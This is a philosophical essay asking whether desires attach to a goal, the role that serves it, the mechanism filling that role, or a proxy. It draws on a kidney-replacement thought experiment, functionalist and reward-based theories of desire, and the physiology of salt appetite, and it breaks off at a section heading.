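# Do desires attach to the parts that serve a goal, to the role those parts play, or to the goal itself?

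## What is the question, and how could it be tested?

A desire is a state of mind with familiar effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) illustrates them with Nora, who desires tea. She typically makes herself a cup, feels an urge for it while she waits, and finds that her thoughts return to it. She might desire the tea, the drinking of it, or the alertness it gives her. These are different things, since a caffeine pill would make her alert without any tea.

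The same difficulty arises with kidneys, which, among other things, keep the body's sodium within narrow limits. If a surgeon replaced both of a patient's kidneys with a device that regulated her sodium exactly as well, would she lose anything she wants? She might say no, because her sodium would be as steady as before, or yes, because she wanted to keep her kidneys.

### Two questions about one desire

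The patient's case raises the question of what her desire is for. A separate question is what makes an inner state a desire rather than a belief or a reflex. People easily confuse the two, partly because the word "function" appears in answers to both.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out rival theories of what must be true of an organism for it to desire *p*. On the action-based theory, which the entry describes as the most widely held, the organism must be disposed to do whatever it believes is likely to bring *p* about. On the pleasure-based theory, it must tend to take pleasure in *p* seeming true and displeasure in *p* seeming false. Other philosophers propose that *p* must appear good to the organism, that its attention must keep turning to reasons for having *p*, or that it must use representations of *p* to drive a kind of learning from reward. Functionalism is another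 such theory, on which a state is a desire because of its typical causes and effects rather than what it is made of.

Each of these theories specifies a relation between the organism and *p* but leaves open whether *p* is "I keep these kidneys", "something regulates my sodium" or "my sodium stays level". A functionalist can therefore consistently hold that the patient wants those two kidneys and would accept no substitute. Her state counts as a desire because of what it does in her mind, but its object may still be those particular kidneys.

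The two questions are connected when someone wants evidence, because what to look for depends on the theory of desire. A defender of the action-based theory would watch what the patient chooses. A defender of the pleasure-based theory would care more about whether she felt relief or disappointment afterwards, and a defender of the learning-based theory would look for the outcomes that strengthen whatever behaviour led to them.

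### Four things the patient might want

The *goal* is the state of affairs that a part or action helps to bring about, here a steady level of sodium. The *mechanism* is the particular part or process that brings the goal about, here her own kidneys. A *functional role* is what a part does within a larger system, described by its causes and effects. For a sodium regulator, the causes are rises and falls in blood sodium, and the effects are that more or less sodium leaves the body. The *realiser* is the physical thing that fills the role in a given case, here the kidneys before the operation and the device after it. A *proxy* is a sign that usually goes with the goal and that a person can want in its place. The taste of salt is a proxy for sodium because salty food usually contains it.

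The patient may want her kidneys, or she may want something to regulate her sodium, whatever it is. She may want only a steady sodium level. Or she may care about none of these and just like salty food.

The encyclopedia entry gives a reason to think there is a fact about which of these she wants. It defends the parallel claim about Nora by listing four outcomes: she gets a cup of tea soon but doesn't drink it, she gets one someday but doesn't drink it, she drinks one soon, or she drinks one someday. If only drinking one soon would satisfy her, that is what she desires, even if she said only "tea". The entry makes the same point about an owl that desires a vole, so the method does not depend on speech.

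Each of the four wants can also be underived or instrumental. An *underived desire* is a want for something for its own sake (many philosophers call it "intrinsic"). An *instrumental desire* is a want for something because one believes it leads to something else one wants. A person can have both kinds of desire for the same thing. The encyclopedia's example is a father who wants his child to do well for the child's sake and also because he would sleep badly otherwise. The patient could likewise want her kidneys for their own sake, for the sake of her sodium, or both.

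A patient who wants the role filled stands in a slightly odd relation to her kidneys. Their working does not *lead to* something regulating her sodium. It is a case of something regulating her sodium. The encyclopedia's term for a want of this kind is a "realizer desire", and its example is someone who wants to be civil and so wants to hold back from yelling at a drunk under the window. Holding back is an instance of civility, not a means to it. (The similar word "realiser" always means the physical thing that fills a role, never this kind of want.)

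A person can want a proxy for its own sake or only as a sign of something else she wants. Dealy (2024), in *On Giving Yourself a Sign*, describes Tom, who has texted his crush Judy to ask whether she is into him and very much wants the reply "Yes". He wants that reply because it would be a sign that Judy likes him, though it would not make her like him. Dealy adopts the term "signatory desire" for wanting one thing because you want another and believe the first is a sign, but not a cause, of the second. The patient could want a salty taste as a sign that sodium is on its way to her blood, or she could want it for its own sake. If she wants it only as a sign, she should lose interest on learning that the food contains no sodium.

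Philosophers already disagree in these terms about hunger. Hunger serves *homeostasis*, the process by which the body keeps a quantity, here stored energy, within limits by correcting departures from them. Matthen argues in *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire* (2023) that hunger is nevertheless an underived desire to eat. Timothy Schroeder holds that it derives from a standing desire to maintain the balance. He attributes this standing desire to the hypothalamus, a region of the brain. Matthen replies that the return to balance would then be what rewards a hungry animal, yet food and sweets plainly act as rewards for rats and people, while blood sugar recovers only after a lag. They disagree partly over the word "derived". For Matthen, a desire is derived only if the subject reaches it by reasoning from a more general desire. Schroeder, as Matthen reads him, also counts a general disposition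 that conditions in the body activate without any reasoning. Defining an instrumental desire as one that rests on a belief follows Matthen's usage, but leaves open what hunger is for.

### Four offers

In a *substitution test*, someone offers a person the goal without the mechanism, or the mechanism without the goal, to see which she wants. In *Getting what you want*, Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019) give a reason to trust such choices over a person's own description of her desires. People tend to do what they believe will satisfy their desires, so what someone accepts or refuses is evidence of what would satisfy her. Their example is Millie, who says she wants to drink some milk but leaves the only milk in the refrigerator, which is spoiled. They argue that she spoke truly but that "I want to drink milk" does not fully specify what she wants.

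A further reason is that, as Dealy observes, wants that depend on a belief tend to vanish as soon as the belief does. Joe, for example, is a health nut who wants to exercise because he thinks it will keep him well. Once he gives up that belief, he no longer wants to exercise, whereas an underived desire to exercise would have survived.

Four offers are enough to tell the patient's possible wants apart, given some stipulations.

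- In offer A the surgeon removes her kidneys and the device keeps her sodium steady.
- In B her kidneys are healthy and working, but she sweats out salt so fast that her sodium falls anyway.
- In C she has no kidneys and no device, yet the sodium she eats happens to match the sodium she sweats out, hour after hour, for life. Nothing would correct a departure, so she has balance without homeostasis.
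- In D she has no kidneys, no device and no balance, only a sodium-free seasoning that tastes exactly like salt.

Her food tastes of nothing in A, B and C. In the table, "accepts" means only that the offer contains the one thing this person wants for its own sake, because nobody would take B or D as a bargain in real life.

| Offer | Wants her kidneys | Wants the role filled | Wants the balance | Wants the taste |
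|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Kidneys gone, a device keeps the balance | refuses | accepts | accepts | refuses |
| B. Kidneys healthy, balance lost for another reason | accepts | depends on the role | refuses | refuses |
| C. Balance holds, nothing regulates it | refuses | refuses | accepts | refuses |
| D. Taste of salt, no sodium | refuses | refuses | refuses | accepts |

The patient who wants her kidneys would refuse Offer A, while the patient who wants regulation and the patient who wants balance would both accept it. Offer C distinguishes these last two because nothing in it regulates sodium. The patient who wants regulation would refuse it, however steady her sodium level, while the patient who wants balance would accept it.

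The cell in row B is uncertain because a functional role is defined by its effects, and the answer depends on which effect is meant. If the effect is that less sodium leaves in the urine when the level drops, her kidneys still fill the role in B, and she accepts. If the effect is that the level stays within limits, nothing fills the role, and she refuses. Anyone who attributes a desire about a functional role has to say which effect defines that role.

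If a patient wants her kidneys merely as a means to steady sodium, her answers follow the balance column, but A and B test her desire in different ways. In B, she can no longer believe that her kidneys keep her sodium steady, and by Dealy's reasoning the desire that rests on that belief should go too. A leaves the belief in place and adds a second means to the same end, so we can expect at most indifference from her, and an indifferent person may keep the organs she has just to avoid an operation. A patient who still wants her kidneys in B, and who does not expect the sweating to stop, therefore gives better evidence of an underived desire than one who turns down A.

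### Why people refuse a substitute

The patient may turn down A because she worries that the device's battery will run out or its seals will leak. Or she may know that kidneys also clear waste from the blood and make hormones, while the device handles only sodium. Neither reason shows an underived desire for kidneys. In both cases she thinks her kidneys secure something else that she wants, and she would accept an offer that also secured it. Similarly, a patient who wants only the balance will refuse C if she does not believe that her luck will last.

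She could also be in Millie's position, wanting steady sodium but not from a machine under her ribs. She would then refuse A, as would someone who wants kidneys for their own sake. Offer B distinguishes the two cases, because she has no use for healthy kidneys that don't keep her sodium steady.

In *Gasoline Gal looks under the hood (post 1 of 3)*, a short story posted online, a buyer's refusal can be read in several of these ways. Gal, who grew up working in her father's repair shop, wants to buy a Chevy, but the seller has replaced its engine with a fuel cell. The car performs as well or better. When she objects, he offers her the proxies too, by making the car's existing speaker roar like an ordinary engine and adding cams for the vibration. She still refuses, and the next day she pays a little more for a car with slightly worse acceleration and a real combustion engine. Her choice suggests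 that she wanted more than performance, but commenters gave other explanations. One pointed out that a mechanic has good reason to want an engine she knows how to repair, and another that imitation vibrations would respond less finely than real ones. When the seller asks whether she wants combustion as an end in itself, Gal answers, "Heck if I know!" Because the story is fiction, it can show only that wanting a mechanism is intelligible.

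Researchers have measured confounds of this kind for another substitution offer, the experience machine. In this thought experiment, which the philosopher Robert Nozick devised in the 1970s, a machine gives you any experiences you like, but none of the events you seem to live through happen. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 84% of the people whom Dan Weijers surveyed would not plug in. But 34% of those refusers rejected the terms of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would malfunction, even though it works perfectly in the story. Weijers attributed a further 10% of the refusals to overactive imagination, citing people who found the machine "scary or unnatural". According to the same article, it is unfair to discard those answers as bias, because artificiality was one of Nozick's main reasons for refusing. Similarly, a patient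 who says that the device "isn't natural" may be reacting to the strangeness of the offer or naming exactly what she wants.

Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, argued that status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to remain the same, best explains why people stay out of the machine. He later asked 82 people to choose for a stranger, Boris, who had already spent half his life in a machine without knowing it, and 54.5% chose the machine for him. But the machine also gave Boris a far more enjoyable life, so people who value reality could still have picked it for the pleasure, as Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*. Rowland rewrote the story so that both lives were equally long and equally happy, the machine could not break, and Boris had to start a new life either way. Of 81 people, 73 then chose the real life.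 This was one small online survey, and it asked what would be best for Boris rather than what people want, but it suggests that some people still refuse the machine when the obvious confounds are removed.

Rowland's design can also be applied to the patient. Suppose her kidneys have already failed, and she must choose between a new pair, grown to match the old, and a device that does everything kidneys do. The operation, risks and upkeep are the same. She can also answer that it makes no difference, an option Rowland's subjects did not have. If she still prefers the kidneys, doubts about the device and reluctance to change no longer explain her preference. But the revised offer could miss an underived desire for the kidneys she was born with. A commenter on Gal's story imagined two identical watches, one of them a gift from a grandfather. A patient who valued her original kidneys the way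 someone might value that gift might not care which replacement she got.

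## What does functionalism say a desire is, and what does it predict?

Functionalists define every kind of mental state, including desire, by its causes and effects. In a deliberately crude example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), pain is whatever state tends to result from bodily injury and to produce anxiety, wincing, a belief that the body is injured and a wish for the state to end. A Martian made of silicon would be in pain if one of its inner states had those causes and effects.

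Functionalists took part of this idea from the logical behaviourists, who tried to translate talk about minds into talk about behaviour. The translations failed because no belief or desire produces behaviour by itself. Gene may believe it is going to rain and still leave his umbrella at home, because he enjoys singing in the rain. Functionalists therefore let the definition of one mental state refer to others. They have done this for desire in two main ways.

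### A disposition to act

The simpler version comes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's 1984 book *Inquiry*. He defines a desire for P as a disposition to act in ways that would tend to bring about P if one's beliefs, "whatever they are", were true. Atheist Ethicist's blog post *On Desire 2018. Part 02* (2018) quotes the passage.

The clause about beliefs allows for mistakes. Suppose the kidney patient wants to raise her sodium and eats a spoonful of sugar, believing it is salt. Her sodium doesn't rise, but it would have if her belief had been true, so the act still counts as expressing the desire.

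The words "whatever they are" also explain why substitution tests work. While the patient believes that healthy kidneys and steady sodium always go together, she expects anything that protects one to protect the other, so her behaviour fits a desire for either. To find out which she desires, someone has to change that belief and see which disposition remains. Offering her a device, or healthy kidneys without steady sodium, is a way to do this.

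The case of Millie and the spoiled milk showed that the definition needs a full description of P. Grant and Phillips-Brown call a disposition like hers "ways-specific" because it leads her to bring about P in some ways but not others.

Some critics think the definition counts too many states as desires. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, recounts Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who turns on every radio he comes across, though he gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. Most people would hesitate to say he *wants* the radios on. In Graham Oddie's version, which Atheist Ethicist quotes, a demon has planted a chip in Radioman's brain that makes him turn on any radio within reach whenever he believes he can.

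A defender of Stalnaker can answer the demon example by pointing out that the chip responds to a single kind of belief, whereas a desire combines with any belief about how to satisfy it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire describes Janet, who wants a yellow mango and is therefore disposed to go to the fridge, go to the store or ask her friend, depending on where she thinks a mango is. Radioman would not cross the street to buy batteries. If he did, and also saved up for radios and bargained for them, it would be harder to deny that he wants them on. Anyone who still denied it would have to think that desire requires something besides action, such as pleasure or a sense that the thing is worth having.

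Other critics think the definition leaves out real desires. A parent may want her child to pass an exam unaided, and any help from the parent would prevent that. Wall (2009), in *Are there passive desires?*, calls such desires "self-passive". The patient could have one, if she wants her body to hold its sodium steady with no help from her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Wall for one reply, that people with such desires are still disposed to act, although reasonable people seldom do. That reply saves the definition but makes it harder to test, because an observer would see a patient who does nothing.

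### Whatever fills the role

David Lewis's version defines desires by more than the actions they cause. Lewis (1972), *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, treats common-sense psychology as a theory everybody already knows, made up of platitudes about how mental states, sensory stimuli and bodily movements cause one another. For Lewis, a desire is whatever state has the causes and effects that the platitudes assign to desires.

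The platitudes cover more than action. A creature that desires something typically also enjoys seeming to have it, thinks it is good, and notices reasons for getting it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no single feature is essential in such theories, and a state is a desire if it plays enough of the role.

This looks circular, because the platitudes about desire mention belief and the platitudes about belief mention desire. Lewis removes the circle with a device that he owes to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. It takes two lines to show on a toy theory of thirst:

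- **Theory:** Going without water causes *thirst*, light from a full glass causes *the belief that water is there*, and the two together cause drinking.
- **Ramsey sentence:** There are states *x* and *y* such that going without water causes *x*, light from a full glass causes *y*, and the two together cause drinking.

The second line contains no mental words. If T[*x*, *y*] stands for everything after "such that", the Ramsey sentence is ∃*x*∃*y* T[*x*, *y*]. Lewis then takes the one pair of states that makes T[*x*, *y*] true and defines thirst as its first member and the belief as its second. This defines both terms together, so neither has to be defined before the other.

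Lewis illustrates the method with a detective who tells the guests in a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. The guests know only what the detective says X did. If they find out that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did those things, and that nobody else fits, they can conclude that X is Plum without any further assumption. Lewis thinks that if two trios fitted the story equally well, "X", "Y" and "Z" would name nobody. A toy theory would therefore be useless in practice, because far too many pairs of states would satisfy it. The real theory needs a great many platitudes. A few of them can be wrong, just as the detective's story could still identify the conspirators if he had one of the times wrong.

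*In defence of folk psychology* (Jackson and Pettit, 1990) uses the same reasoning to explain that the Taj Mahal has no desires because nothing in it has the right pattern of causes and effects. The explanation doesn't need to mention that the building is made of stone.

Lewis's version is vague, since nobody has specified how much of the role a state must fill to count as a desire. Philosophy, Etc. (2005), a philosophy blog, imagines "Neutrals", who act but feel neither pleasure nor displeasure. The blog would not call the states that move them desires, but allows that the word "desire" may express two concepts, only one of which requires feeling. The Neutrals plainly have desires on Stalnaker's definition, but on Lewis's, the states that move them fill only part of the role, and common sense may not settle whether that part is enough.

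A more general objection is that the effects of wanting are only its symptoms. Neil Roughley, in *Wanting\*, and Its Symptoms*, accepts that wants have characteristic effects but argues that a want need not motivate. He thinks that any definition in terms of effects distorts the "primarily first-person" character of wanting. The patient who says "I want to keep my kidneys" is taking a stand on what is to happen, not predicting her own behaviour as an observer might. If Roughley is right, functionalism misdescribes what a desire is, but a substitution test can still provide good evidence of what someone desires, much as a fever is evidence of an infection.

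### The role and its realiser

Functionalists disagree about whether a desire is the role or the thing that fills it. Suppose that in humans a pattern of neural activity, N, fills the role of thirst. *Role functionalists* hold that thirst is the property of being in some state or other that fills the role. *Realiser functionalists* hold that thirst, at least in humans, is N. Similarly, "sodium regulator" can mean whatever regulates sodium, or it can mean the kidneys, which happen to do it.

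Lewis took the second view. He argued that a mental state is by definition the state that occupies a certain causal role, and that physiology may show that a certain neural state occupies that role. If it does, the mental state is that neural state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis* notes that he called this an identity theory (a theory on which mental states are physical states) and used it to reconcile the identity-theory tradition with functionalism.

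The role view allows a human being and a silicon Martian to share the same desire, while the realiser view makes it easier to see how a desire causes anyone to act. If N is sufficient to move the patient's hand to the salt shaker, the further property of being in some state or other that fills the role seems to cause nothing more. Defenders of the role view reply that this argument assumes too narrow an idea of causation, because it would also rule out most of the causes that biologists cite.

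Neither view settles what a desire is for. The patient wants water, and a realiser functionalist who identifies her thirst with N is not claiming that she wants N. A role functionalist is not claiming that she wants some role filled, either.

### What a part does and what its owner wants

Functionalism predicts that a person doesn't desire something just because one of her parts has the function of doing it. A patient's kidneys regulate the sodium in her body, but to desire steady sodium, she needs a state with a different role, one that combines with her beliefs to steer what she does.

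Having an organ that serves a goal is neither necessary nor sufficient for desiring that goal. A child who has never heard of sodium has kidneys that regulate it perfectly, but she has no disposition to choose whatever she believes will keep it steady. A patient whose kidneys have failed may think all day about keeping her sodium steady. This leaves open whether a kidney could itself have desires, but even if it did, they would not automatically be the person's.

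Lewis's version complicates this prediction slightly. One of the platitudes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's list is that creatures tend to desire what they need to survive and reproduce. People need steady sodium, so a functionalist has some reason to look for a desire for it. But the reason is weak, because a platitude about what creatures tend to want doesn't show that the child wants steady sodium, and her need could equally well explain a liking for salty food. Whether she has the desire therefore depends on the rest of the role, and in her case nothing else in it involves sodium under that description.

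### Replacing a part of the mind

Functionalism also makes a prediction about parts of the mind itself. Suppose a group of brain cells makes salty food attractive to a patient when her sodium falls, and a surgeon replaces the cells with an implant that responds to the same signals with the same outputs. Functionalism predicts that all her desires will stay the same.

The prediction follows from the Ramsey sentence. That sentence specifies only that some states have certain causes and effects. If the old cells supplied a state that satisfied it, and the implant supplies another with the same causes and effects, the sentence remains true. The patient will crave the same foods in the same circumstances, make the same trades and feel disappointed by the same outcomes. (Philosophers who think that felt experience depends on more than role will doubt that the craving must *feel* the same.)

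Role functionalists can add that she has exactly the same mental states as before. But for realiser functionalists, if her craving was the activity of those cells, that particular state has gone and another has taken over its role. In a footnote, Lewis allows that different states, neural or otherwise, may fill the same roles in different organisms, and that an identification may hold only for a given person. On that reading, the patient still craves salt, but her craving is now a state of the implant.

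A later argument by Lewis makes this prediction less certain. He imagined a madman whose pain has none of the usual causes and effects, and held that the man is in pain when he is in the state that fills the role of pain for the rest of humanity. If the same rule applied to cravings, the patient's implant might not give her one, because an implant is not what fills that role in most people. A functionalist who wants the prediction to hold without exceptions should therefore decide what fills the role by what happens in the patient, or adopt the role view.

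The condition that the new part has the same role is also very hard to meet. Functionalists define mental states in relation to one another, so a small change in one may affect many others. An implant that made salt attractive a little sooner could change what the patient plans for dinner, what she remembers fondly and what she will pay for crisps. Because Lewis allows for near matches, she would still have desires, but some of them might differ from the ones she had before.

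Functionalism predicts that a perfect replacement changes none of the patient's desires, but the operation can still make one of them impossible to satisfy. She may have very much wanted to keep every cell of the brain she was born with. After the operation she still wants that, because the implant preserves her desires, but she can no longer have it.

### Wanting the part itself

Functionalism also predicts that someone can want a mechanism for its own sake. Stalnaker's definition puts no limit on P, so P can be "I keep these kidneys". The patient has that desire if she is disposed to protect them even when she believes a substitute would do everything they do. As in Offer B, she must also remain disposed to protect them after learning that they no longer help with anything else she wants.

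Even if a state's role alone makes it a desire, the person who has the desire may care about more than the roles things play. A chess player can believe that any object can serve as a king if the players move it correctly, and still refuse to give up the king her grandmother carved.

We can measure how much she wants her kidneys in the same way. On the usual account, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one desire is stronger than another if, all else being equal, the agent would act on it when she believes she can satisfy either but not both. A surgeon could therefore improve the device in steps, offering, say, a shorter recovery, then fewer hospital visits, then an extra year of life. The point at which she accepts shows how much of these benefits she would give up to keep her own kidneys. Someone who wanted her kidneys only as a means would switch at the first improvement,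 provided she trusted the device and did not mind the operation.

However, a disposition to protect a part is not always a desire for it. People blink to protect their eyes before they have time to form a belief. By Stalnaker's standard, this reflex is not a desire, because it doesn't change with a person's beliefs about what would keep her eyes safe. A desire to protect her eyes would dispose her to use whatever means she thought would work.

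### Theories that tie desire to learning

Other philosophers accept that desires typically cause action but identify desires with one particular mechanism behind it. Timothy Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly hold that to have an underived desire for P is to "constitute P as a reward". They use "reward" to mean something that triggers a certain kind of learning, whether or not it is pleasant or earned.

Pober explains the mechanism. The reward system keeps computing how much reward the organism is receiving now and how much it can expect in the near future. It then compares what has arrived with what it had predicted:

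prediction error = reward received − reward predicted

If a monkey's reward system predicts a reward of 2 and the monkey receives 5, the error is +3, and whatever the monkey did becomes more likely. If the monkey receives nothing, the error is −2 and the behaviour becomes less likely. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, an organism desires juice if its reward system is organised so that representations of getting juice contribute to this error, which acts as a learning signal.

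Pober thinks this attributes the wrong desires to people. Marge is disgusted by the thought of frogs' legs but eats some to be polite and loves them. Homer remembers adoring Milky Way bars as a child, and his mouth waters as he unwraps one, but he finds it far too sweet. The original theory seems to imply that Marge wanted frogs' legs all along and that Homer had not wanted a Milky Way for years. Its defenders can reply that Marge wanted something like food that tastes of chicken and didn't know that frogs' legs qualified. But that reply implies that people are poor judges of what they want, and Pober finds it more natural to say that Homer did want the bar and that Marge acquired a new desire.

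His main argument is that a desire has to move someone to act before she gets what she wants, whereas the signal of received reward comes only when she gets it or afterwards. He cites an experiment by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues in which monkeys could get apple juice by pressing the left of two levers after a light blinked. In early trials, the monkeys' dopamine cells, which are the usual candidate for the learning signal, responded when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned the task, the cells responded to the light instead.

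On Pober's Revised Reward Theory, to desire P is to predict, through this system, that P will be rewarding. The desire is a standing readiness to produce a learning signal at cues for P. A trained monkey produces the signal when it sees a light that predicts juice, but it desires the juice. Pober separates the object of a desire from the cue that triggers the signal, and anyone asking whether a creature wants sodium or a salty taste will need the same distinction. Arpaly and Schroeder object that predictions can be true or false and desires cannot. Pober rejects the objection, partly because their own theory already holds that desires involve representations.

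The two reward theories differ most clearly from functionalism over a creature that pursues goals without a reward system. An animal might form beliefs, plan routes and gather food, but have aims that are fixed from birth and never change in response to reward. This animal has desires by Stalnaker's definition, and probably by Lewis's too, because common-sense psychology contains no platitude about prediction errors. It has none by either reward theory. If it guarded one of its own limbs against an equally good replacement, then of these theories, only the functionalist ones would let us say that it wanted that limb for its own sake.

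The reward theories and Stalnaker's definition differ on whether a creature that learns from reward, but by its nature cannot move or feel, can have desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a learning-based theory implies such a creature could desire sunny days without being pleased by them or motivated to do anything about them. Under Stalnaker's definition, it could not desire them because it has no disposition to act.

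Pober regards the theory as compatible with functionalism because he describes the reward system by its inputs, its outputs and the computation between them. In mammals, a circuit of dopamine cells in the midbrain is supposed to carry out that computation, but a machine or an octopus that carried it out with other materials would also have a reward system. The theory replaces the broad role that common sense assigns to desire with a narrower one that neuroscientists are supposed to have found underlying it.

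The method behind the theory, which Pober calls natural kindism, also doesn't require denying that the animal without a reward system has desires. It starts from the common-sense role of desire and looks for what fills that role in a given species. In this animal, that would be a different mechanism. One could then conclude that there are two kinds of desire, or that scientists should stop using "desire" as a single category, as Paul Griffiths argued for "emotion" because it covers such different mechanisms. To deny that the animal has desires, one must also claim that whatever fills the role in humans is what desire must be in every species. That claim is hard to defend while researchers still dispute, as Pober acknowledges, whether the dopamine circuit computes reward even in mammals.

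### The thermostat's wiring

Functionalism faces a different difficulty if the relevant role lies entirely inside the head. In a simple thermostat, a strip of two metals bends as the temperature changes, opening or closing a switch. Suppose the switch closes below 20 °C. Closing it warms a cold room back towards 20 °C if it controls a heater, but chills the room further if it controls an air conditioner. The strip and switch do the same thing in both cases, so nobody who examined them alone could tell whether they served to heat or cool the room, or whether two thermostats in one room were working together or against each other.

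The same seems to hold for brains. An observer who first met a person with an electrode constantly stimulating her reward circuit might conclude that human beings value pleasant brain states, while one who first met people gathering food and raising children might conclude that they value nutritious food and healthy babies. Yet the brains could be much alike, so the role a state plays within the head does not seem able to determine what the person wants.

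Functionalists can reply that their theory doesn't confine a desire's role to the head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on functionalism calls a theory "long-arm" if it describes inputs and outputs as events involving things in the world, such as fire trucks, water and lemons, and "short-arm" if it describes them as activity in sensory receptors and motor nerves. On a long-arm theory, the heater is part of the thermostat's role, and the two thermostats have different roles. A kidney's role is also long-arm, since its effects include sodium leaving the body.

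Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth illustrates a problem with the wider role. Twin Earth is an imaginary planet whose rivers hold a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical structure. A hiker on Earth and her double on Twin Earth both come in thirsty, say "I want some water" and head for the kitchen. If the role includes the liquid itself, they want different things, even though the same explanation seems to fit both of them. A short-arm theory counts their desires as the same but defines them in terms of human nerves, so a Martian with different nerves could not share their thirst.

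Some functionalists respond by splitting what a desire is about into two parts. The desire's role inside the head sets a rule, such as "the clear liquid that fills the rivers here and relieves this dryness", and the environment determines what fits the rule. The hikers follow the same rule but want different liquids. Such a rule also distinguishes wants that pick out the same things. Even if every animal with a heart also has a kidney, wanting a pet with a heart differs from wanting a pet with a kidney.

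The thermostat has no beliefs, and this limits what it can show about people. Suppose that a plumber swaps the hot and cold taps in the patient's bathroom. The patient turns the left tap, gets cold water, and tries the other one. Her first movement brought about cold water, but by Stalnaker's definition she wanted hot, because hot water would have come if her belief about the taps had been true. The swap gave her a false belief without changing her desire, whereas a thermostat's wiring alone determines what it counts as wanting.

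This defence still depends on the outside world, though less directly. An observer who sees the patient turn on the left tap once could suppose either that she wants hot water and thinks the tap is hot, or that she wants cold water and thinks it is cold. To choose between these, he has to know what she believes about the taps, and that depends partly on what caused her beliefs. If she has got hot water from the left tap for years, the first description is more likely. Functionalists therefore have good reason to include the environment in the role of a belief, even if they would prefer to keep it out of the role of a desire.

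Including the environment settles whether the thermostat works for heat or for cold, but not which warm thing it works for. If someone holds a candle under the metal strip, the switch stays open and the heater stays off while the room freezes. One could say that the thermostat works for a warm room and the candle has interfered, or that it works for a warm strip and is working correctly. The wiring is the same either way. A craving for salt has a similar chain of connections, from the taste on the tongue to the sodium in the food to the sodium level in the blood.

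## What does an animal that lacks salt want?

Researchers can do to a rat roughly what the candle does to the thermostat, by giving it the taste of sodium without the sodium, or the sodium without the taste. A rat that is short of sodium develops a strong *salt appetite*, a drive to seek and eat salt. Zhang, Berridge, Tindell and colleagues (2009) point out in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* that laboratory rats and people today almost never run short, because their food contains plenty of salt. An experimenter can therefore produce the appetite in an animal that has never had it.

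### How the kidneys hold on to sodium

In a healthy animal, the kidneys can deal with a modest shortage by themselves. They begin by filtering the blood, which lets water, salts and other small molecules through and keeps back cells and most proteins. Physiology textbooks usually put the filtered volume at about 180 litres a day for an adult. Each litre contains about 140 millimoles of sodium, so the daily total is

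180 × 140 = 25,200 millimoles, or about 580 grams of sodium.

That is the amount of sodium in nearly 1.5 kilograms of table salt. An adult who eats 4 grams of sodium a day must retain more than 99% of the sodium that passes through the filters to avoid running short.

The filtered liquid runs down long tubules whose walls return most of the sodium to the blood. According to *Sodium and Water Homeostasis in Children*, a medical review, the first stretch of tubule takes back about 66%, a hairpin bend called the loop of Henle takes back 25%, and the last stretches take back about 6%. These approximate figures would leave 3%, or 17 grams a day, in the urine. Most people eat far less than that, so someone whose sodium level is steady must recover over 99%. Most of the water returns too, leaving only about 1.5 litres of urine a day.

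The last stretches are where the body makes its fine adjustments. A course text, the University of Guelph's *Regulation of Fluid Volume*, describes the steps:

1. Water follows sodium, so when the body loses sodium, the volume of the blood falls and so does its pressure.
2. Cells in the small arteries that supply the filters respond to the lower pressure by releasing an enzyme, renin.
3. Renin turns a protein in the blood into angiotensin I, which another enzyme turns into angiotensin II.
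4. Angiotensin II narrows the blood vessels, which raises the pressure quickly, and causes the adrenal glands, which sit above the kidneys, to release the hormone aldosterone.
5. Aldosterone makes the last stretches of the tubules take up more sodium, and water follows it back into the blood.

If the pressure rises too far, stretched muscle cells in the heart release a hormone with the opposite effect. This chain starts with blood pressure rather than sodium, so even the kidneys depend on a sign that usually accompanies the goal.

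None of this requires the person to do anything. When people switch from a high-salt to a low-salt diet, aldosterone restores their sodium balance within days, according to *Disparity in the regulation and prevention of water versus sodium imbalance*. They may find their food bland, but they don't feel the renin or want more aldosterone. Philosophers call such processes *subpersonal*, meaning that they belong to a part of the person rather than the whole person. By the functionalist's standard, these processes are not the person's desires.

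But angiotensin II and aldosterone also act on the brain, where they increase the desire for salty food. A person who is short of sodium can notice this desire, though she can't notice what the hormones do in her kidney tubules.

### When the kidneys cannot hold on to it

An animal without adrenal glands makes no aldosterone, so its kidney tubules reabsorb too little sodium. This is dangerous because even a small drop in reabsorption causes a large loss. A human adult whose kidneys reabsorbed two percentage points less of the filtered sodium would lose nearly 12 extra grams a day, about three times what she eats.

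Animals without adrenal glands quickly die from losing salt, according to VIVO Pathophysiology's *Taste Preferences*, but they prefer salty water to pure water and can survive if they have it to drink. Jalowiec (1968), in *The Interaction of Behavioral and Physiological Mechanisms in the Restoration of Body Fluid Balance*, cites a 1936 paper by the psychobiologist Curt Richter for the discovery that rats without adrenal glands take more salt. These rats have no aldosterone, so their appetite cannot depend on it. Angiotensin II can also contribute to salt appetite, and *Signal Transduction of Mineralocorticoid and Angiotensin II Receptors in the Central Control*, a review, reports that the two hormones together increase it more than either does alone.

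In 1940 Richter and the paediatrician Lawson Wilkins described the same craving in a boy of three and a half whose adrenal glands did not work properly. He had eaten plain salt at home since infancy, and "salt" was one of his first words. The hospital staff put him on a standard diet and he died within about a week, and doctors understood only afterwards that the salt had been keeping him alive.

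In these cases a want has taken over a job that a part of the body used to do. Sodium regulation is a functional role, which the glands and kidneys mostly fill in a healthy rat. After the operation, the rat has to drink to replace the sodium it loses, so its appetite becomes one of the realisers of the role. But knowing what the appetite does doesn't tell us what the rat or the boy wanted. The boy knew nothing about sodium, and could have wanted salt because it had made him feel better in the past or simply because he liked the taste.

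### A lever that rats had learned to avoid

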